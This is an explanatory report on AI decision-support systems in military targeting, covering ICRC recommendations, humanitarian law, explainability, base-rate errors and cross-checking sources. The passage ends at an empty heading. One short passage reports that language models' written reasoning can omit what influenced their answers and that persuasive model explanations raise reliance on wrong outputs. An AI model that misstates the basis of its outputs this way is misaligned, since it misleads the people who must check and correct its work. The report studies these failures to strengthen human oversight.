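# Understanding and challenging military AI outputs, and limits on use including nuclear command

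## Military decision-support tools and the law their users must apply

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to give a human decision-maker analyses, predictions or recommendations. Armed forces use such systems to plan supplies, equipment maintenance and troop movements, but lawyers worry most about uses that directly affect people, such as helping decide whom or what to attack, or whom to detain and for how long. The software combines data such as satellite images, sensor readings, social media feeds and mobile phone signals. It then shows its user an output, which may be a label, score, ranking, prediction or proposed action, and a person decides what to do next.

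Users of military decision-support tools have duties under international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties may fight an armed conflict and protects the people affected by it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate from states under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, fears that users will approve outputs they can neither understand nor check. Its fullest set of proposals so far is the annex to its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, of April 2025. Some of the proposals concern design and procedure, so that users can question what the software shows them. Others would keep AI out of certain tasks altogether, most clearly nuclear command and control.

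### From a sensor reading to an attack

Militaries can use software at many points in the process that leads to an attack. Arthur Holland Michel catalogued these points in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a March 2024 report commissioned by the ICRC. A hypothetical target shows how they connect.

A radar picks up an unfamiliar shape on a road. One program correlates the radar return with a camera feed, a step analysts call fusion. A recognition tool compares the result with the signatures of known objects and labels the shape a military truck. Another tool flags the truck because it differs from the usual traffic on that road, and a tracker follows it to a yard behind a row of houses.

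The next questions are whose truck it is and how much it matters. Software that analyses phone records may indicate that a man who rides in it receives far more calls than other suspected fighters. An analyst could take that as evidence that he is a leader, but he could also be the only person in the district who repairs generators. A prioritisation tool ranks the truck near the top of a list of possible targets.

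At the planning stage, if there are several targets and few weapons, an optimisation program proposes which weapon to use on which target. A weapons-effect model predicts what a given bomb would do to the truck and the houses, based on the blast radius and how well the buildings are likely to withstand it. To estimate civilian harm, the user enters the weapon, the delivery method, the type of target, and whether civilians are present and how far away they are, and the program returns a score. In many modern armed forces, the decision goes to a more senior commander if the score is above a set threshold. Tracking continues during the attack, because the truck may drive off or children may walk into the yard.

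Each tool uses the earlier outputs without checking them. If a baker's truck has been misidentified as military, the program that estimates civilian harm calculates the damage around it and cannot detect the mistake. Holland Michel's report for the ICRC calls this a cascading error. Where armed forces link the tools automatically, fewer people are involved between steps, and a single complex system may allow its user only to approve or refuse a finished plan.

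Military use of AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) has grown quickly. Holland Michel, who did many of his interviews in 2021, wrote in his 2024 report that modern machine learning was not yet widely used in the critical roles close to an attack. In the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), Yéelen Marie Geairon described AI-DSS as fully integrated into current conflicts, mostly in planning, targeting and the assessment of effects.

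### Written rules, learned patterns and types of output

A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies a formula written by a person. The same figures always give the same range, and a user who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. But rule-based systems like this one do not account for anything their rules leave out. Conventional tools for estimating civilian harm, for instance, may miss people or vehicles passing by when the bomb lands. Adding more rules helps only up to a point, and designers in the 1980s found that systems with too many rules became impossible to maintain.

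A machine-learned system gets its rules from examples. Engineers supply images that people have labelled "truck" or "missile", and training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The system then scores how closely a new object resembles what the model has learned. The main difficulty is probably that users have no written rule to read and no easy way of telling whether the score rests on the vehicle's outline or on the muddy track where most trucks in the training images happened to stand. Holland Michel's report for the ICRC stresses that such systems contain elements of randomness and may give different outputs for the same input. That is true of some, but an image classifier whose parameters no longer change will normally return the same score for the same picture. The examples also become outdated in war, because an enemy who knows what the software looks for will change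 how trucks look and move.

Outputs also differ in how far they go beyond the data. A descriptive output identifies what is there, such as an armoured fighting vehicle. A predictive output estimates what is likely, such as where a convoy is heading, based on its size, direction and speed, or whether a man is a fighter, based partly on whom he knows. A prescriptive output recommends an action. In an ICRC example that combines all three, the system gives 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank posing a threat, and proposes a strike with long-range artillery.

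The ICRC asks for particular caution with prediction and prescription, with good reason. A second photograph can settle whether a vehicle has a turret, but there may be no comparable way to check a prediction about someone's intentions. Still, description, prediction and prescription are less distinct in a learned system than they sound. Even the label "truck" is an estimate, and a user who treats it as plain description is no longer asking how sure the system was.

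### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI treats these weapons as a separate concern from AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS). The two differ in who or what starts the attack. The ICRC's 2019 position paper, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, says that an AI system that initiates an attack itself, instead of advising a person, is effectively an autonomous weapon. The presence of AI does not determine whether a system is an autonomous weapon, since air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple written rules, and the same target-recognition software could run in a weapon or on an analyst's computer.

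A wrong identification by an autonomous weapon leads directly to harm. With an AI decision-support system, the harm comes only if a user acts on the mistake, as the ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) points out. Every proposal for making outputs easier to understand and challenge depends on the user having time between the output and the act. If a user has only a few seconds per target and approves nearly all of them, the system differs little from an autonomous weapon, even though its legal classification stays the same.

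### The rules on attack

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The basic rule, distinction, requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An army's ammunition truck will usually meet the first condition by its nature. A civilian lorry that carried shells last week may not meet it today, but the recognition tool would not detect the change because it measures the lorry's shape, which stays the same.

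Objects that become targets only through their use are therefore hard for software to identify. The ICRC article on bias gives the example of a system for finding temporary command centres. If its training data poorly reflect local religious and cultural practice, the system may misclassify a peaceful gathering as enemy activity. Whether a civilian may be attacked also depends on conduct and timing, because civilians lose protection from attack only for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. Receiving many phone calls does not establish that a person is taking a direct part.

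Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. If there is doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is being used to contribute to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The treaty sets no percentage at which doubt ends. A confidence score of 85% reflects the software's estimate. The user cannot tell from the score whether the remaining doubt is the kind these rules cover, and other information may increase or reduce that doubt.

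Under the proportionality rule, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can estimate the deaths, but military advantage has no unit of measurement, and the treaty leaves the comparison to the judgement of those who plan and decide on the attack. An army's approval threshold determines which rank must approve an attack, so an estimate below it does not show that the attack is proportionate.

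The rules on precautions apply before and during an attack. Those conducting military operations must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must call off or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. For the truck, this might mean sending a drone for a second look, using a smaller weapon or waiting until the driver leaves the yard.

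What counts as "feasible" depends on the time and information available, so the law can require more of a user who has a good tool. A commander probably could not lawfully ignore a reliable warning that a family lives above the garage. For the same reason, the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* concludes that a user who relies on a single output is unlikely to have met the duty to assess the available information.

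### Why the ICRC wants humans to decide

The ICRC's legal argument starts from the premise that IHL addresses people, who comply with it or break it and whom courts try for violations. In its 2019 position paper, the ICRC concluded that combatants must make the judgements of distinction, proportionality and precaution themselves and cannot transfer the responsibility to a machine. The ICRC also makes an ethical argument, developed mainly for autonomous weapons, that moral responsibility and human dignity require a human agent to make the decision to use force.

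A further, technical reason comes from an August 2024 article by Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. They argue that AI performs well on goals programmers can turn into mathematical problems, such as where to position forces, but that the evaluations IHL requires are qualitative, depend on context, and do not convert into formulas or numerical values.

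The legal argument establishes who answers for an attack, but not how much of the reasoning that person must do without help. The ICRC accepts that some states already compute civilian casualty estimates and that commanders use them as one source among others. The technical argument could weaken as systems improve, but the ICRC does not rely on it alone. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that every attack needs human judgement even if a system can apply IHL accurately, according to an Arabic news report, El Balad's *الصليب الأحمر يحذر*. On that view, no level of accuracy would be enough to let the software decide. A human signature is not enough either if the signer has acted only as what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp".

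### What the tools are supposed to improve

Armed forces want these systems chiefly for speed. In a report for the ICRC, Holland Michel cites an experiment in which a tool for developing courses of action cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes, and estimates that finding and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours. Supporters also expect decisions to be more consistent and draw on more information, with fewer lapses from fatigue or stress. The case for these systems is easy to see in air defence, where a small crew cannot watch the whole sky.

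Some of the claimed benefits are for civilians. The ICRC suggests that AI could gather open-source information about where civilians are, help planners choose a weapon that does less incidental harm, track civilians' movements and alert forces to their presence, or recognise the emblems that mark hospitals and other protected places. Zhou and Greipl propose software that maps how infrastructure connects, so that planners can see that a strike on one substation would also stop a distant water pump. They also report that tools built specifically to protect civilians were largely missing in 2024, and doubt whether armed forces were investing enough in the data these tools need.

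The ICRC's 2025 statement to the Security Council, *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, recalls that promoters advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. It adds that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. These examples are a reason to distrust sales claims, but they don't show how much the software contributed to the devastation. Commanders who accept many civilian deaths will cause them with or without AI. Zhou and Greipl address the software's role more directly, arguing that an AI-DSS cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy and may carry it out faster and on a larger scale.

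### How the proposals developed

The 2019 position paper already contained the main idea, that armed forces may need to design decision systems to work at "human speed". In November 2022 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy held workshops with legal, military and technical experts. Two reports followed in March 2024, one on the workshops and one by Holland Michel. Commenting on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC asked for measures that leave users of these systems "able to understand and challenge their outputs" and give them enough time to deliberate. Building on this, Zhou and Greipl's August 2024 article suggested checking outputs against a second source of data, limiting systems to clearly defined tasks, excluding them completely from nuclear command and control, and possibly constraining those that go on learning while in use.

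The sixteen recommendations of April 2025 cover design, data, testing, legal review, training, operational use, detention and review after use. Some are worded more strongly than others. Developers "should" build interfaces that let users challenge an output, and armed forces "should consider" slowing down at some points. But users "must" assess information from all sources reasonably available, and AI-DSS "must never" enter nuclear command and control. Neither the special caution about predictive and prescriptive tasks nor the possible constraint on continuous learning became a separate recommendation.

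The ICRC wrote its submission for a UN process that General Assembly resolution 79/239 began in December 2024. A report by the Secretary-General came next, then resolution 80/58, then an informal exchange in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026, *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*). *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchange as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The Asser Institute (2026), whose researchers took part, noticed a growing recognition at the exchange that decision support raises separate questions from those about autonomous weapons.

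The ICRC launched its sixteen recommendations, which it still called preliminary, at a public event, *AI in Military Decision Making*, with a lawyer from the defence company Helsing on the panel. Its push for a treaty has concentrated on autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) told states that the draft before a UN expert group was a sufficient basis for negotiating binding rules on them. Spoljaric gave her Security Council speech on 24 November, according to Javan Online's Persian report *کمیته بینالمللی صلیب* (2026). The week before, a review conference in Geneva had ended without a clear mandate to begin negotiating rules on autonomous weapons.

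## Showing users how an output was produced

In the second of its sixteen recommendations, the ICRC asks developers to design screens that present information coherently, don't overwhelm users, and let them challenge the output. To help users challenge it, designers should make the system as transparent and explainable as they can. Users should be able to understand the causal link between inputs and outputs, how the algorithm works, and the weight and age of the underlying data.

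The ICRC wants states to prohibit any autonomous weapon whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. It only recommends that an AI-DSS be explainable, presumably because a person still decides whether to act on its output. Most of the recent research on how much explanations help that person is discouraging. Explanations often make people more willing to follow an output, whether or not it is right.

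### A manageable amount of information

Every item that makes a system more transparent also gives the user more to read. If a recognition tool labels a truck as military, the screen could show the radar return, the camera frame, the other labels the tool considered, the time of each reading, a dozen similar images from the training data and a report on how the tool did in tests. An analyst with two minutes would read very little of that.

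Designers usually present this information in layers. The opening view might show the label, the score, the time of the last observation and a warning if an input is missing. One click opens the camera frame, and another opens the technical detail. Hurried users may never click, so anything that could overturn the output should be on the opening view. If the tool scored "refrigerated lorry" almost as high as "military truck", the analyst needs to see that more than a description of the software.

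A display can also be short because it merges several analyses into one verdict, which leaves the user less to question. Doctors seem to dislike this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians accepted an AI system's findings about an image more readily than its overall synthesis, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves.

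In its 2024 comments on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC described the right information to show users as whatever type, quality and quantity improves their understanding in practice. Developers can only establish this by watching people use the screen, with some wrong outputs mixed in among the right ones, rather than by inspecting it themselves.

### The link from input to output

The simplest aid is a source link. An analyst can click on "military truck" to see the camera frame, or on a sentence in a summary to see the intercepted message behind it. Engineers can provide this for any system, however opaque, if they record its inputs. If a language model wrote the summary, the link lets the analyst check whether the message contains the claim. But a source link shows only what the software received, and some of that may have had no effect on the output.

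Feature attribution is an attempt to find out which parts of an input affected the output. In one version, a program covers a small patch of the image, runs the recognition tool again and records how far the score falls. It repeats this for every patch and colours the picture accordingly, producing a saliency map. With phone records, the program removes one item at a time, such as the number of calls, and shows the effect of each removal in a bar chart. Two widely used methods refine this idea. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the system's answers. SHAP averages the difference an item makes over many combinations of the other items.

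Attribution is most useful when it highlights something obviously irrelevant to the label. If the map highlights the muddy track instead of the vehicle, the analyst has good reason to distrust the label. A map that highlights the vehicle is much less informative, because a civilian truck also has wheels and a cab.

The phrase "causal link" can also mislead. If a man's score drops when the program removes his phone records, the screen can show that those records helped cause the score. But that doesn't establish that people who receive many calls are leaders. The analyst needs other information to decide whether that inference is sound.

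A screen can also show similar past cases. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, lists such example-based methods, along with feature importance and saliency maps, among the common ways of explaining individual predictions. The software retrieves the training images its model treats as closest to the new one, along with their labels. People are good at comparing pictures, so an analyst may see at once that the nearest "military trucks" all have a canvas cover that the new vehicle lacks. Comparing two people's patterns of calls is harder. The label on a past case may also be wrong, especially if an analyst applied it to someone whose role was never confirmed.

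### How the algorithm works

A rule-based program can display the rule it uses. For example, the user of a conventional civilian-harm estimate could see the distance, the blast radius and the formula that combines them. A learned model may have millions of adjustable numbers, and printing them all would reveal the whole model without helping anyone understand how it produced an output.

The ICRC points out that every decision-support system relies on assumptions about what its measurements mean. In a rule-based system, "someone who receives more than fifty calls a day is probably a leader" would be a line of code that a reviewer could find and delete. A learned system may contain the same assumption without anyone having written it. The more complex the task, the more assumptions the system contains, and the harder it is for developers to show them to users.

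Developers can describe how a system behaves. A model card is a short document that states what a model is for, what data its developers used, how well it did in tests and where it fails. For the recognition tool, a card might record that the training images came from two desert regions in daylight, that the tool found nine in ten military trucks on open ground but only six in ten under trees, and that nobody had tested it in snow. In its sixth recommendation, the ICRC similarly asks developers to record the limits of their testing and make them available to users, including when they have tested a system only in simulation.

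A card in a folder is unlikely to help someone who has to decide in a few minutes. The interface could display the card's limits when they apply, for example "no test results for snow" when snow is on the ground. Engineers would have to write each limit in a form that software can compare with current conditions, which is easy for the weather and hard for something like an unfamiliar local custom.

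When a system links several models, explaining one of them does not explain the whole system. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that transparency has to cover each layer, whether a neural network or written rules, as well as the combination of layers, and calls this "highly challenging". A user might have a good explanation of why one tool recognised a truck and why another ranked it highly, yet miss that the second tool treated the recognition as certain.

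### The weight and age of the data

The age of live data is easy to show. Each reading can carry a timestamp, so the analyst sees that a drone filmed the truck four minutes ago but the phone location dates from yesterday morning. A single timestamp for the whole output would be worse than none if it referred to the newest reading, because the oldest reading the output depends on is usually the one to worry about.

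A screen can also show when and where the model's training images were collected, but users cannot tell from the dates how much the model's performance has declined since then.

It is harder to show users how much each source counted. When a system fuses radar, camera and phone data, the weight of each source is often set by training rather than chosen by engineers. Mishra and colleagues review research showing that models trained on several kinds of data often rely on whichever kind is easiest to learn from. Some models that combine images with text make little use of the image. A model's accuracy does not reveal which source its prediction relied on, so a display that lists three sources may describe an output that rests almost entirely on one. Methods for measuring each source's share exist, but they were designed for developers, and researchers have rarely tested them with the people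 who use the output.

### What a confidence score covers

Uncertainty estimates, usually given as confidence scores, also help users question an output. Engineers call the scores calibrated if, for example, about 95 of every 100 outputs scored at 95% are correct. They check this on test cases with known answers. Calibration may not hold in another region or season, or when the enemy changes its behaviour, so users need to know what the test cases were like.

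The user also needs to know what a confidence score measures. If the screen shows "in military uniform, 95%", the score measures how closely some clothing resembles uniforms in the training images. Even a perfectly calibrated score does not establish that attacking the person is permitted.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates the features that make someone a lawful target from what he calls proxy features, which only tend to accompany them. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is a proxy for that membership. Uniforms are a very good proxy in a war between regular armies that make their soldiers wear them, but a poor one in many modern conflicts, because fighters dress as civilians and some civilians wear surplus camouflage.

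Belonging to the armed forces doesn't always make someone a lawful target either. The law protects medical personnel, soldiers too badly wounded to fight and soldiers who surrender. Wolf notes that a system would need further features to exclude them. If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, attacking him becomes unlawful, but a score based on his clothes stays the same. The score also doesn't account for the family standing next to him, whose likely deaths matter for proportionality.

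Better wording on the screen would help, such as "clothing resembles an enemy uniform, 95%; surrender, injury and medical role not assessed". Users could then see what the system had not assessed, though someone would still have to assess it. However, *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research institute HCSS, describes a tendency to turn complex legal and ethical judgements into numeric thresholds.

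When there is no uniform to identify a fighter, a system may combine many weak proxies. Wolf gives an invented example in which a person who shows all ten features in a set has a 90% probability of belonging to an armed group. With nine features, the probability falls to 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it may be 70%. One feature that points the other way, such as being a woman, could lower it to 0.1%. A screen that shows only the final probability hides which features were present, and an analyst might have an innocent explanation for several of them.

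Someone must also decide how high a score has to be before the system proposes a target. In another of Wolf's examples, 99% of people who match the full profile are members of the group, but half of all members do not fully match it. Lowering the requirement to a 90% match finds more members but also picks out more civilians. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing between missing targets and endangering civilians, and a user who sees only "above threshold" cannot tell how they made that choice.

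### Rare targets and false detections

A system can have an excellent test record and still be wrong about most of what it flags. The following figures are hypothetical.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles use the roads of a district and 100 of them are military. The software detects 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. It therefore flags 90 military vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones. About 15% of the 585 vehicles on the analyst's list are military.

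The cause is the base rate, the share of all vehicles examined that really are military. Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more detections than a high success rate among the rest. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of detections that are right is

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

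With the same software on different roads, the results change completely:

| Military vehicles among 10,000 | True detections | False detections | Share of detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

An army that tested the software near the front, where half the traffic was military, would find it highly reliable. If the army then used the same software in a town behind the lines, most of the alerts would be false.

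The problem doesn't show up in the usual accuracy figure. In the original district, the software classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so a supplier could honestly advertise it as 95% accurate, even though a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

Confidence scores have the same weakness. Suppose engineers calibrated the score on test images, half showing military vehicles and half showing civilian ones. Among vehicles that scored 95%, 19 were military for every civilian one. In the district, civilian vehicles are 99 times as common as military ones. If the vehicles otherwise look the same as those in the test images, there will be 99 civilian vehicles for every 19 military ones at that score, so a vehicle marked "95%" will have only about a 16% chance of being military.

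The term "false positive rate" has two common meanings. Wolf first describes the rate of false positives as the rate at which a system classifies non-targets as targets, which would be 5% here. In a later example he uses the phrase for the share of flagged cases that are wrong, which would be 85%. A screen or model card that gives a "false positive rate" without defining it could mislead even a careful reader.

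A better display would say that about 15 of every 100 vehicles the software flags in this district are military. That figure depends on the base rate, the share of all vehicles in the district that are military, which in war is often a guess. If only 50 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, the figure falls to about 8 in 100. An army can improve the guess by checking a random sample of detections, but it also needs to estimate how many military vehicles the software missed.

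### Whether an explanation matches the system

Researchers call an explanation faithful if the factors it cites actually produced the output. An explanation can be convincing but unfaithful. For example, "the vehicle has a gun mount" will satisfy an analyst who can see a gun mount, even if the model responded to mud in the image.

Testers can check the results of attribution methods directly. If a saliency map marks the wheels as important, a tester can see whether covering them with a grey square lowers the score more than covering a random patch of the same size. The check is imperfect because an image with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may be reacting to the square.

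Mishra and colleagues review research showing that different methods often produce conflicting explanations of the same output from the same model, so the choice of method can decide which item an analyst sees at the top of the bar chart. The research also shows that when a system combines several kinds of data, computing attributions separately for each kind can make it look as if the model relied on them jointly when it hardly did.

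With language models, the explanation is itself generated text. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by the US Army's research laboratory and two universities. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict from a few facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They told it to explain each prediction in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. The prediction was the same in all three styles for 56 of 58 income cases and 55 of 58 student cases.

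The instruction changed how forcefully the model argued, but the prediction hardly moved. The three texts may well have cited the same facts, and the researchers were not testing faithfulness. But in the persuasive version they told the model to give its decision before its explanation, so the explanation could not have guided the decision.

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, but it may omit other things that influenced it. One way to test for such omissions is to add a hint to the input, such as a note that an earlier analyst had marked the truck as military. If the hint changes the answer and the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is unfaithful. Researchers have found models doing this. An analyst should therefore check a model's stated reasons against the sources rather than treat them as a record of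 the computation.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A faithful explanation is of little use if people still approve wrong outputs. To find out whether they do, researchers have to count how often people accept right outputs separately from how often they reject wrong ones, because an interface that makes users agree with everything will also make them accept all the right outputs.

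Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people online and gave each of them 20 cases. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in one of the three styles. Explanations didn't meaningfully change how accurate people's decisions were, but they made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The more persuasive texts also seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

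Mishra and colleagues found a similar result with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. An AI system advised them using photographs and technical specifications, and it was right 75% of the time. When given explanations, people followed the advice more often whether it was right or wrong, so the explanations did not help them find errors.

Explanations nevertheless improved people's overall accuracy in that experiment. Agreeing more often helps when an AI system is right three times in four. The benefit would disappear on a list of vehicles of which only 15% are military, because agreeing more often would mostly mean accepting more mistakes. Used-car buyers are very different from targeting staff, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

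The same experiment tested showing users what each source indicates before the software combines the sources, a feature that seems well suited to military systems. Some participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. When the two agreed, participants followed the advice more, even though the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. Their response was understandable, because agreement is usually some evidence of correctness in ordinary life. More worryingly, visible disagreement had no effect. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

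People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to whether the explanations help them avoid relying on wrong answers. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants received reasons for an AI system's verdict, some received an explanation of its uncertainty, and others received neither. Those who had explanations rated them as helpful, but relied on wrong answers about as much as those who had none. They also reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%). A few said they had found errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations.

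The format of an explanation affects people differently depending on their experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When a wrong suggestion contradicted their first choice, people without experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time if it came with a written explanation, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group most, at 59.0%. An army could not assume that a display that works for engineers will also work for commanders.

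Some results are more positive. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI system was unreliable, and notes that people are more likely to question the system's decision when a visual and a written explanation conflict. This is hard to reconcile with the used-car result, where conflict between sources had no effect. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports that explanations written by a language model from relevant cues helped people recognise false claims. Marusich and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that information about uncertainty led to better decisions than a prediction alone.

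The most likely reason for the difference is that users can check some explanations but not others. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to independently verify a claim predicted their reliance better than the presence of an explanation did. A reader can look up a quotation that an explanation calls fake, but has nothing to look up when told that a student will fail because of his study habits. For the truck, an analyst can test the statement "the tool detected a gun mount here" if it links to the frame, but a fluent paragraph on why the vehicle is probably hostile gives the analyst nothing to test.

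None of these experiments involved soldiers deciding on attacks. Trained analysts may know more about the subject and take more care than the participants did. They may also be tired, frightened and short of time, which would strengthen automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it.

### Three objections

Some critics will say the ICRC is asking for the impossible, because a complex model may use patterns that people have no words for. The ICRC accepts that machine learning can make it impossible for users to understand how and why a system produced its output. Wolf doubts that an operator could retrace a classification based on many features in the time military operations usually allow.

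A commander may not need to retrace how a system produced its output. Officers have long used informants whose minds they cannot inspect, and have judged them by their record and by what else is known. For a recognition tool, knowing the evidence and the error rate in similar conditions may be enough. Judging by record works less well for predictions about people, because an army may never learn whether a man it killed was a fighter, which leaves the record unreliable. In such cases, an army could at most use an unexplained score to decide where to look, and the lack of explanation would be a strong reason not to use it in deciding whom to attack.

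The experiments support a different objection, that explanations may do harm by making wrong outputs more convincing. Removing explanations would not obviously be safer, since a label alone gives users even less to question. The results are a reason to avoid persuasive text. Designers can instead show evidence, and display any evidence against the output prominently. They can also measure success by how many wrong outputs users reject. If an explanation doesn't help users reject wrong outputs, the developer should leave it out, even if users like it.

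Military officers are likely to raise a third problem, that a model card would help the enemy. If a card states that the recognition tool misses trucks under netting at dusk, an enemy who reads it learns how to hide trucks. But the ICRC asks developers to disclose the limits of testing to users, not to the public. Armed forces already teach radar operators what their equipment cannot detect while keeping its performance secret.

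If the card is secret, outside researchers cannot check it. An army might also restrict it so tightly that the analyst on duty cannot read it. That would be a mistake, because an enemy can still discover some weaknesses by watching which vehicles survive. The ICRC also warns that adversaries can make learned systems fail in ways their operators often cannot detect. A user who has never heard of a weakness is unlikely to suspect it when the screen shows a clear label and a high score.

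## Enabling users to check and reject an output

An analyst who doubts the label "military truck" needs other evidence to check it against, time to check it, and the authority to reject the output if that evidence doesn't support the label. Each is of little use without the others. For example, an analyst with time and authority but no second source can only re-examine what the system already shows.

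The ICRC asks for interfaces that let a user challenge an output, but its recommendations don't describe what should happen after a user does.

### Evidence from a second source

Under the ICRC's thirteenth recommendation, users must not treat an output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, such as whether a truck is a military objective. They must cross-check it against all other reasonably available intelligence, and the same applies to decisions about whom to detain. The ICRC reasons that other sources may show that an output is incomplete or wrong, or misses something about the local situation.

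A user could satisfy the wording of that rule with as little as an old map that shows a barracks nearby, since the map is another source. A second source helps more if it is often right and, above all, if it tends not to make the same mistakes as the first.

In the district described earlier, the recognition software flagged 585 vehicles, of which only 90, or about 15%, were military. Suppose a second source, such as a listening post that picks up military radio traffic, is used to check those 585. It detects 80% of military vehicles and raises a false alarm on 10% of civilian ones, and its errors are independent of the software's. It flags 72 of the 90 military vehicles and about 50 of the 495 civilian ones, so about 59% of the vehicles that both sources flag are military.

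The software's list contains 90 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, so the odds that a listed vehicle is military are 1 to 5.5. Confirmation by an independent source multiplies those odds by the source's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate. Here that is 80 ÷ 10 = 8, which gives odds of 8 to 5.5. If a third independent source of the same quality also checked the list, about 92% of the vehicles left on it would be military. But each check also discards some real targets, and only 58 of the district's 100 military vehicles would pass all three.

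An attacker who fired at everything on the 59% list would still hit about two civilian vehicles for every three military ones. And even that figure holds only if the sources are independent. If the second source is another program that analyses the same camera feed in the same way, it will confirm all 585 vehicles, and the share stays at 15%. Most real pairs of sources probably fall somewhere in between:

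| How the second source treats the software's 495 false detections | Military vehicles confirmed | Civilian vehicles confirmed | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 10% of them (independent) | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| Flags 30% of them | 72 | 149 | 33% |
| Flags 50% of them | 72 | 248 | 23% |
| Repeats the same feed | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Two sources that use different sensors may still not be independent. Recognition tools from different companies may have been trained on the same public images. A tarpaulin over a load of bricks may mislead both a drone camera and a satellite. A written report can also repeat the software's own label, which intelligence officers call circular reporting. For example, an analyst notes "suspected military truck" in a log, a colleague copies it into an intelligence summary, and a week later a search tool retrieves the summary as confirmation.

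Engineers can measure how much two tools tend to make the same mistakes if they have cases with known answers. They take the civilian vehicles that the first tool wrongly flagged and count how many the second also flags. If the second tool flags 10% of civilian vehicles in general but 50% of the ones the first tool wrongly flagged, the two share a weakness. An army that has never made this count should not multiply the two tools' error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong.

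Users are unlikely to notice unaided when agreement between two assessments carries no information. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people followed advice more often when two assessments agreed, even though the agreement was uninformative. A person can also be a poor second source. An analyst who reads the label "military truck" before opening the camera frame already knows what to look for. Her assessment would add more if she described the vehicle before seeing the label.

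The cross-check also has to test the fact the commander needs to know, such as whether a man is a fighter. A second phone database may confirm beyond doubt that he receives forty calls a day, but call volume is only a proxy for being a fighter, and measuring it twice doesn't show whether he is one.

Sometimes there is no second source because cloud covers the road or the enemy has jammed the drone. Users don't have to obtain a source that isn't "reasonably available", but the ban on relying on the output alone still applies. They can therefore wait, look for other evidence or let the truck go.

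### Errors that pass from one tool to the next

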